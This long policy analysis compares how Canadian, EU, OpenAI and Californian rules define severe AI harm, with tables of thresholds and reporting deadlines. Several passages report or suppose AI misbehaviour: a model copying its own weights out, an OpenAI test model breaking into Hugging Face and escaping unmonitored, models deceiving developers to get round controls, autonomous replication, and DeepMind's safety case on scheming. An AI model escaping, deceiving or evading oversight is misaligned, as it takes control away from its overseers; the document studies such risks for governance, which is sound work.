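The 2024 draft would produce better evidence on whether the levels are accurate. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and use these records to correct problems. Researchers could then check whether Level III systems make more serious errors than Level I systems. If a Level I system often caused losses that people couldn't recover, that would be strong evidence that its total score understated its impact. The draft would also require a senior official to approve each assessment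 and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive.

### Harms outside a single assessment

The assessment grades one system for one purpose, so it handles accumulated harm poorly. Suppose three departments use separate systems to refuse a disabled man a benefit, a training place and a housing grant. The impact of each refusal might be moderate and reversible, but together they could leave him homeless, and no department would assess the combined effect. The proposed list of unacceptable uses mentions cumulative impacts as something to consider but does not score them.

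The stereotyped images in the first test case would also get no grade, because an image generator doesn't make an administrative decision. An AI system that people had lost control of could also kill them without making one. Even if a government system could cause such a disaster, the highest grade is Level IV, which would apply equally to a permanent injury to one person and the deaths of millions.

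AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues for stronger rules for advanced AI in federal institutions, including continuous monitoring, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The group compares these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. They would be excessive for a system that manages passport queues, but they would make a department describe the worst credible outcome rather than list it among smaller concerns.

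The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones only if departments significantly modify them. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the Canada Revenue Agency as excluded under the law that created it. The agency collects taxes and pays the Canada Child Benefit, which makes it the closest Canadian counterpart to the Dutch tax authority, but it doesn't have to complete the assessment. The draft amendments only encourage such agencies to meet the requirements as good practice.

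## The European Union's tests for high-risk uses and systemic risks

The European Union mostly decides in advance which uses of AI are dangerous, whereas Canada scores each government system separately. The EU chooses which uses to list based on measures of magnitude. A system's place on a list determines the duties of the company that makes it and the organisation that uses it.

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers companies and public bodies. It prohibits a few practices, such as most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. It requires some other systems to disclose that people are dealing with AI, and places almost no requirements on the rest. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

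The European Commission's *Article 3*, a copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It gives no formula for combining them, so an assessor could multiply the two or, as the United Nations recommends for human rights, give severity more weight. The Act doesn't define severity, so other articles cover the number of victims and the chance of undoing a harm.

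### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under Article 7, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use without new legislation if the use falls within one of these areas and poses at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The Commission explains these conditions in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

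The Commission can't add a ninth area this way, so a use outside the eight stays off the list, however severe its harm, until legislators change the law. The Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

To compare risks, the Commission considers a system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes and the harm it has already caused. Springlex's copy of the article, *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, also lists the potential extent of the harm, which covers its intensity, whether it can affect many people, and whether it falls disproportionately on one group. Algolia's copy, *Article 7*, includes whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, whether they are in a weak position, and how easily the result can be corrected or reversed.

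Article 7 therefore covers severity, breadth and irreversibility, but the rule on reversibility does little to separate one use from another. Under the law, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easy to reverse. Suppose software for emergency calls sends two ambulances late, and one patient suffers an extra hour of pain while the other suffers permanent brain damage. Both outcomes damage health, so neither is easy to reverse in the legal sense. Almost any use that could qualify for the list would meet this criterion.

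The rule stops a company from arguing that a wrongful refusal is harmless because the victim can appeal. But the EU could have blocked that argument and still recorded whether victims usually recover.

The Act also doesn't make clear whether a new use must match the mildest use already on the list or a typical one. If it only has to match the mildest, adding one milder use would lower the standard for every later addition.

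### What the first review did with the criteria

The Commission must review the high-risk list and the prohibitions every year. Its first review, dated 20 May 2026, recommended no additions to the high-risk list.

The Commission consulted member states and received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others. It also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database that collects mainly news reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as copyright. About 30 per cent warranted further examination, and a third of those, roughly 380, concerned the high-risk areas. The Commission published no severity ratings for them and warned that the database's short summaries often lacked the details it needed.

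According to the published reasons, cameras that detect traffic offences stayed off the high-risk list because traffic offences have milder consequences than crimes, which is a judgment about severity. Software for independent study stayed off mainly because there was little evidence of harm and no recorded incident.

The second reason is weak for rare disasters. One member state suggested covering AI that helps officials decide who may own a gun or work with explosives. The Commission found "scant evidence" that this use deserved high-risk status and decided to monitor it. A system that wrongly approved one dangerous applicant in 100,000 might go years without a reported incident, and the first could be a mass shooting.

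Therapy chatbots show how the areas covered by the high-risk list limit which uses it can include. Several stakeholders and one member state wanted tighter rules for these chatbots, but the Commission found that most did not fit any listed use. It will first see how well existing rules work, including the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Judging by OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, many users may be at risk in the meantime.

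The review found one gap in the Act's bans on manipulative AI. They did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, because such systems don't manipulate the victims into harming themselves. Legislators have since banned both in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Because the law bans the practice, no single image has to reach a severity threshold, which the thousands of Grok images would probably not have met individually.

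### How a provider identifies a systemic risk

For general-purpose models, the Act regulates systemic risk, which Article 3 defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. Unlike some American rules, the Act does not define "significant" by a number of deaths or amount of damage.

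Developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation. Its chapter on the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the Act, and six contributing ones.

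| Characteristic | Role | What it means | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | The risk comes from abilities at the level of the most advanced models | None |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | No figure given | Magnitude |
| Spread at scale | Essential | The impact can pass to products built on the model | Breadth |
| Depends on capability | Contributing | The risk grows as models become more able | None |
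| Depends on reach | Contributing | The risk grows as more people use the model | Breadth |
| High velocity | Contributing | Harm may arrive faster than anyone can limit it | None |
| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | One harm can trigger others | Breadth and catastrophic potential |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Repair takes extraordinary effort, money or time, or is impossible | Irreversibility |
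| Asymmetric impact | Contributing | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Catastrophic potential |

Speed and cascading effects are useful additions because they help explain why a small failure might become a disaster. But none of the characteristics directly measures how badly each victim suffers. Providers estimate severity and probability later, after deciding which risks are systemic. Samwald and colleagues say that, in cases of doubt, readers should interpret the whole appendix in light of probability and severity. They don't specify how many contributing characteristics make a risk systemic, so two companies could assess the same risk and reach different conclusions.

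A company that signs the Code compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then examines their characteristics and sources and decides which are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more harmful.
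- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

For each systemic risk, the company develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can express the estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or as ranges of probability and financial damage. For the four specified risks, it must also define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The company should go ahead with a model only if it judges the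 risks acceptable after adding a safety margin.

A tier therefore measures a capability that could lead to harm. A company can test whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but it can't test how many people a future attack would kill. However, a capability may be a poor guide to how severe the harm would be, for example if the model can plan an attack but the materials are almost impossible to buy.

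### Where the four risks came from

Samwald and colleagues write that they based the four risks on the Act's types of risk, the characteristics and sources in the Code, and international approaches. They don't publish a comparison of the four with the risks they left out, so outsiders can't check how much the characteristics affected the choice.

*EU AI Act in Action*, by the law firm Akin, lists the systemic risks in the first draft, from November 2024. They include the same four, in slightly different words, along with the use of AI to automate AI research and large-scale illegal discrimination. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, reports that the draft already classified systemic risks by type, nature and source. The four risks were therefore listed eight months before the experts published the final characteristics, but an earlier version of the characteristics also existed by then.

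Automated AI research is no longer on the list of risks, but the Code still includes it as a capability that could contribute to other risks. The definition of loss of control also mentions models that create or improve AI. Discriminatory bias is now one of the model tendencies that providers should consider as a source of risk.

The characteristics alone don't easily explain the different treatment of discrimination and manipulation. Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to sort job applications, and it marks down people with foreign names. This harm arguably has five of the six contributing characteristics. It depends on reach and spreads quickly. It may cascade, since people who can't find work may lose their homes, and a lost career is hard to restore. A single decision in training could cause all of it.

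Software much weaker than the most advanced models can also discriminate, so if "specific to high-impact capabilities" means that only those models can create the risk, discrimination fails an essential condition for systemic risk, however many people it harms. The same reading would cast doubt on whether manipulation qualifies, since weaker models can also write propaganda. One possible reply is that persuasion improves as models become more capable, while bias need not get worse. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the source of the harm more than its magnitude.

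METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, links the four risks to cascading effects, asymmetric impact and the difficulty of containing the harm. A company can use these characteristics to justify the four, but the template came after the Code and isn't the drafters' own account of why they chose these risks. The experts most likely started with risks that already worried AI safety researchers and used the characteristics to narrow and defend the list.

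### The dispute over discrimination and other rights

The place of fundamental rights changed between drafts.

| Version | Discrimination and other rights harms |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination is one of six listed systemic risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Rights harms are in a separate group, for which risk tiers are optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Providers must consider rights harms when compiling their list, but need a full assessment only if they judge a harm systemic |

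The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) proposed tougher measures for higher risk tiers and for "uncertain risks of severe harm". A developer would have to act against a severe risk or show convincingly that it was extremely unlikely. This principle gives priority to possible disasters with little evidence behind them over familiar, well-documented harms.

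Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the experts' summary of the third draft, which made tiers compulsory only for "selected systemic risks". The article lists what became optional, including risks to privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, the environment and critical infrastructure, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

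Campaigners objected to the text. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, protested against reducing protection for children and fundamental rights to voluntary measures in an appendix. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, warned that the text was moving away from the spirit of the Act. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, called the definition of systemic risk too narrow and easy to circumvent.

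The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the most detailed argument. The group blames the experts' interpretation of the Act, which limited compulsory assessment to risks that strictly emerge from high-impact capabilities and, the group argues, excluded harms that the Act itself recognises. The wording of the Act supports the objection. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and *Recital 110*, part of its explanatory introduction, mentions discriminatory content. Those words would be nearly useless if these harms almost never qualified.

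The group also argues that the draft made the EU an international outlier, since the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats privacy and environmental risks as systemic. This point is less convincing because that report uses "systemic" for the broad social effects of widespread AI use, and it classes both loss of control and bias as malfunctions. By its labels, loss of control wouldn't be a systemic risk either.

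The chairs invited written comments until 30 March 2025 and planned extra workshops with civil society, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final text, the closest thing to a reply from them, kept the four compulsory risks but requires providers to consider rights harms when they compile their list, with non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images among the examples. Providers must also describe this process to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

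This addressed only part of the criticism. A provider can still examine discrimination, decide that it isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and stop. WITNESS still concluded that the drafting had put private companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protection.

There is a good case for a short compulsory list. A few developers make the most advanced models, and they can test a model for weapons knowledge more easily than they can find out how thousands of employers use it. The Act's high-risk rules already cover recruitment software, but they mainly address the finished system, and an employer may be unable to find or correct a bias that came from the model's training.

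### Serious incidents

Companies must also report some harms after they happen. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers almost the same harms as the OECD's, from deaths to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the OECD counts only serious violations of rights, while the Act counts any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

A single unlawful refusal of a loan could therefore qualify, while damage to property must be serious. The definition doesn't mention the number of victims.

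The Act covers breadth in a separate definition, that of a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states, for example when one operator does the same unlawful thing in at least three. The definition depends on the number of countries, so a breach that harms a few hundred families across three countries might qualify when one that harms 40,000 families in a single country might not.

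In their own chapter on advanced models, Samwald and colleagues give different deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
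| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is later than the one for reporting a disrupted power grid, so the deadlines depend more on urgency than on severity. This makes sense if a disruption is still spreading and the authorities can limit it. But a company may not know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, and waiting to find out would make the deadline much less useful.

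The cybersecurity category is valuable because it applies even if nobody has been harmed. If a model copied its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to an outside server, its developer would have to report this within five days. That could give the authorities a warning about loss of control before anyone died.

### The three test harms

| | A: stereotyped images | B: Dutch childcare benefit | C: loss of control |
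|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | Not a listed use | Probably listed, under essential services | Not a listed use |
| Code of Practice | The provider decides whether the risk is systemic | Doesn't apply, because the model had a single purpose | Compulsory assessment |
| Serious incident | Only if the images lead to a breach of rights obligations or serious harm | Yes, for the breach of rights | Yes, if anyone dies or a model escapes |

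Some stakeholders complained that the high-risk list doesn't mention welfare clearly enough, but the Commission found that it probably already covered algorithms that flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud. The Dutch model did much the same thing, but its harm affected families in one country, so it probably wouldn't count as a widespread infringement.

The Code gives loss of control more attention than a risk without precedents would get under the high-risk rules. Samwald and colleagues cite the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and expect companies to consider where research is heading. By contrast, the Commission looked for demonstrable risks when it reviewed the high-risk list. It would be hard to show that an extreme harm with no past cases meets that standard.

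Stereotyped images do worst, because they rarely produce a reportable incident and weaker models can make them too.

### The position in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI set later dates for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office more enforcement powers, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes. The National Law Review gives the main dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

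| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the prohibitions and of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

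The Commission can now fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It enforces the Act, not the Code, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. The AI Office could therefore decide that discrimination by a particular model is a systemic risk even if its developer concluded otherwise. CSET suggests that the Code may also shape expectations of frontier developers outside Europe.

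Because of the delay, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to recruitment and welfare systems until December 2027, while developers of the most advanced models already have to assess loss of control. The EU's legal duties therefore currently give priority to the risks of these models, whichever harm is worse.

The rules on incident reporting are less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for reporting serious incidents, but the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, whose main obligations don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft guidance that September, and the Commission doesn't appear to have finalized it. In the draft, the Commission aims to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible. The draft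 excludes serious incidents involving general-purpose models, which fall under a separate reporting duty.

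## Severity thresholds in OpenAI's framework and California law

The EU's rules for advanced models cover risks with a "significant" impact but give no figure. OpenAI's framework and California law set numerical minimums, and they cover a risk only if the harm could reach the minimum. Smaller harms are excluded entirely, whereas a company that ranks harms by severity still deals with the least severe ones, but last.

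The main argument for thresholds is cost. In August 2026, OpenAI described new monitoring that checks the internal activity of its most capable models as they process each piece of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), this adds about 20 per cent to the computing involved. A company can't spend that much on every kind of harm, so it needs a rule for choosing.

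### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and the second version, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. The second version defines severe harm by its magnitude, as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these conditions, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta.

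| Condition | Meaning | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Likelihood, loosely |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm | None |
| Severe | A plausible scenario reaches the thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage | Severity and breadth |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of about 2021 | None |
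| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it | Irreversibility |

OpenAI requires a risk to meet every condition, whereas the UN's human rights test needs only one factor to make a harm severe. OpenAI's fifth condition covers harm that is either immediate or irreversible, so it excludes only harm that is both slow and repairable. A cyberattack that blacks out a country for a week meets this condition because people feel it immediately, even if engineers restore everything. A slow poisoning that causes permanent illness also meets it because nobody can undo the harm.

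The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests its models for two levels of capability in each area. At the "High" level, a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, a model creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

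A second list, the research categories, holds capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five conditions. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on it, even though a nuclear weapon could kill thousands, because OpenAI argues that it can't fully study the risk without classified information. Autonomous replication, in which a model survives and spreads without human help, is on it because OpenAI thinks its own account of how the harm would happen is too immature. The potential for extreme harm is therefore necessary for OpenAI to track a capability, but not sufficient.

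### Which condition did persuasion fail?

OpenAI tracked persuasion under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework and stopped in 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaves persuasion to the Model Spec (its rules for model behavior), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

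OpenAI has never said which of the framework's five conditions persuasion fails. It says the framework focuses on risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. That may be true, but the need for such solutions is not one of the five conditions.

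The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only specific, measurable threats that meet all of its criteria. He could find only one technical ground for dropping persuasion, the "instantaneous or irremediable" condition, which he had already attacked when Meta proposed it. He accepted that other teams and society should handle moderate persuasion risks. But he argued that OpenAI could not leave others responsible for a model persuasive enough to change a whole country's politics, and that a preparedness policy should track risks long before they become problems.

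His reading fits the nature of the harm, because propaganda usually works slowly and a society can in principle correct false beliefs. But voters can't easily reverse an election decided by manipulation, and if a campaign incites a massacre, the deaths are permanent.

The framework's structure suggests instead that persuasion failed the severity condition. If it had failed only because its harm is slow or hard to measure, OpenAI should have moved it to the research categories, as it did with nuclear weapons. Persuasion appears on neither list. Taken literally, this means OpenAI judged that persuasion lacked the potential to contribute to severe harm at all. This reading also matches OpenAI's reference to its definition of severe harm.

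That judgment is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement. OpenAI tracks that capability because faster AI research could have severe consequences that are hard to predict and might be irremediable, but it doesn't estimate the deaths or damage that could result. A persuasive model that destabilised a large country could also have severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI may have good reasons to worry more about self-improvement, such as the risk of losing control of the AI, but it didn't publish a comparison that would let outsiders check those reasons.

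The decision changed the point at which OpenAI looks for the harm. OpenAI tests a model for tracked capabilities before release and may have to delay the release until safeguards are ready. Misuse investigations mostly begin after someone has started to use the model.

### Manipulation returns through the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The Code makes harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, so OpenAI restored the subject, which it had dropped a year earlier. The new document covers election interference, influence operations and other campaigns to manipulate the public.

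The return of manipulation is only partial. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It also estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but not of manipulation. The Code calls for measurable tiers for all four, so the lack of tiers for manipulation looks like a failure to follow it.

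OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, since an influence operation may consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts, and only the pattern across accounts reveals it. But monitoring after release can't help OpenAI decide whether to release a model.

OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm. Its governance document adopts California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, which is at least 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money. When it published the governance document, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

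Constantin reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the older framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. By then OpenAI also suspected that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten version of the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave another model the same rating on 5 November. The five conditions therefore seem to remain in force, with persuasion still outside them. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so.

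### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California put its threshold into law on 29 September 2025, when the governor approved California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law defines a catastrophic risk in several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, would materially contribute to the harm. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
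- The harm kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or costs over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

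The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires both casualties or damage on a set scale and the involvement of weapons, crimes or the evasion of control. Summaries often blur these requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists them as alternatives. A model that escaped its developer's control and did no damage would pose a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably go on to cause harm on the required scale.

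The law also excludes some risks, including those from information already publicly available in a similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as a loss of property. Without that exclusion, a drop in share prices after an AI accident could have met the threshold.

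Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law mainly determines which risks a company has to write about, so the company can omit risks that fall outside the definition. The law doesn't ban models that exceed a threshold. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts this focus on catastrophic risk with concerns such as misinformation and privacy.

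### What the numbers imply

OpenAI's framework and California law each have one threshold for the number of victims and another for financial damage. Dividing the financial threshold by the number of victims gives the amount of damage that counts as much as one victim.

| Scheme | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
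| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | 100 or more deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Top level in the survey of 272 experts | More than one million deaths | $100 billion or more | $100,000 |

These ratios affect priorities, although none of the drafters presents them as the value of a life and the categories of victim differ slightly. Under California's law, an attack that destroyed $1.1 billion of data and hurt nobody would qualify, while one that killed 40 people and damaged little property would not. The experts' survey equates each death with far less money, so a purely financial disaster reaches the top level much more easily.

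Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared California's law with the December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models. That version set a threshold of 100 deaths instead of California's 50, and the same threshold for damage, but New York's figures have since changed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill had also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which would exclude many unlikely disasters.

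Governor Kathy Hochul signed the December version of New York's RAISE Act on condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final law as close to California's, with a few important differences. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the compromise replaced much of the original text with California's.

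The amendment to New York's RAISE Act most likely changed its harm threshold. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the definition of harm is among those aligned, a disaster that kills 60 people would now count in both states instead of only in California. New York's definition would also have the weaknesses of California's, including the single-incident condition.

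### Twenty million losses of $100

If an AI system took $100 from each of 20 million people, the losses would total $2 billion, twice California's threshold. Whether the law covered them would depend on how they happened.

If a frontier model, acting without oversight, breaks into a payment company one night and takes $100 from every account, the theft is probably a single incident, and it qualifies if the total exceeds $1 billion. If the same model spends two years deceiving people out of $100 each, each theft is arguably its own incident and falls far below the threshold. On that reading, the law would count a theft of just over $1 billion from one bank but ignore a larger total taken from many people one at a time.

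The law doesn't define a single incident, so a court might treat two years of fraud by one model as one incident. The bill's history makes that less likely. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes an earlier draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Two years of fraud would fit "course of conduct" well, but the final law keeps only "a single incident", and a court could infer that legislators wanted the narrower meaning. The casualty threshold also fell from the draft's 100 people, so the bill became broader for deaths and narrower for harm that builds up.

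Accumulative harm falls outside California's law for this reason. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides would exceed the threshold for deaths in total, but no single incident would. In the Dutch childcare benefit case, the compensation paid so far already exceeds the law's threshold for damage, but the harm came from thousands of separate decisions over several years. (The Dutch model was also far too small to count as a frontier model, and officials made the decisions.) Stereotyped images are even further from meeting the thresholds, because they cause no injuries or property damage that could be added up. Some researchers argue that harms of this sort can build up to a catastrophe, but the law would not count it as one.

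There is still a strong argument for the single-event condition. A law that added up losses would treat almost every popular product as a catastrophe. For example, a chatbot that wasted $3 a year for each of its 500 million users would cause $1.5 billion in losses. A single event is also easier to investigate, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, exists to deal with emergencies. Consumer protection law may suit small frauds better.

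The earlier wording would have answered much of this argument. A scheme or course of conduct needs a common plan or pattern, which would cover two years of fraud but not minor annoyances among unrelated users. A minimum loss per person would also work. With a $100 minimum, ten million victims would reach the threshold, while the chatbot that wastes $3 a year would not count.

OpenAI's definition doesn't require a single incident. A model that killed 40 people in each of 100 separate accidents could meet its threshold, because it would have caused 4,000 irreversible deaths. The $100 thefts would still fall short, since 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, would each have to lose $100 for the total to reach $200 billion.

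### Reporting harm below the threshold

California law requires frontier developers to report some events that are much smaller than a catastrophe. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes one death or bodily injury.

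According to the Assembly committee, legislators made several changes in response to opponents, including narrowing some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the category covering weight theft doesn't require a report. Under the EU's Code, a developer would have to report the same theft within five days.

OpenAI underestimated the abilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face and was not monitoring it when it escaped, Constantin reports. If the model injured nobody, as seems likely, the incident doesn't count as a reportable loss of control in California. OpenAI might still have to report it under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. But that category requires a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour that a test was designed to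 provoke. A developer could therefore lose control of a model, learn a lot about how it happened and have no clear duty to tell the state.

### A safety case without a definition of severe harm

Google DeepMind has used the term "severe harm" without setting any threshold. In 2025 its researchers published a safety case arguing that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

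In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett and five other reviewers report that the safety case never defines severe harm or explains why it leaves out lesser harms. An earlier DeepMind paper had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which ones qualify.

DeepMind has a point that a company shouldn't decide alone how many deaths matter. But the reviewers reply that, until society agrees, a developer has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. They chose a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind could now use the figure in California's law, which elected legislators chose.

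The missing definition affects whether DeepMind's argument works. DeepMind claims that people under normal workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. Barrett and his colleagues offer two counterexamples that involved no need for stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

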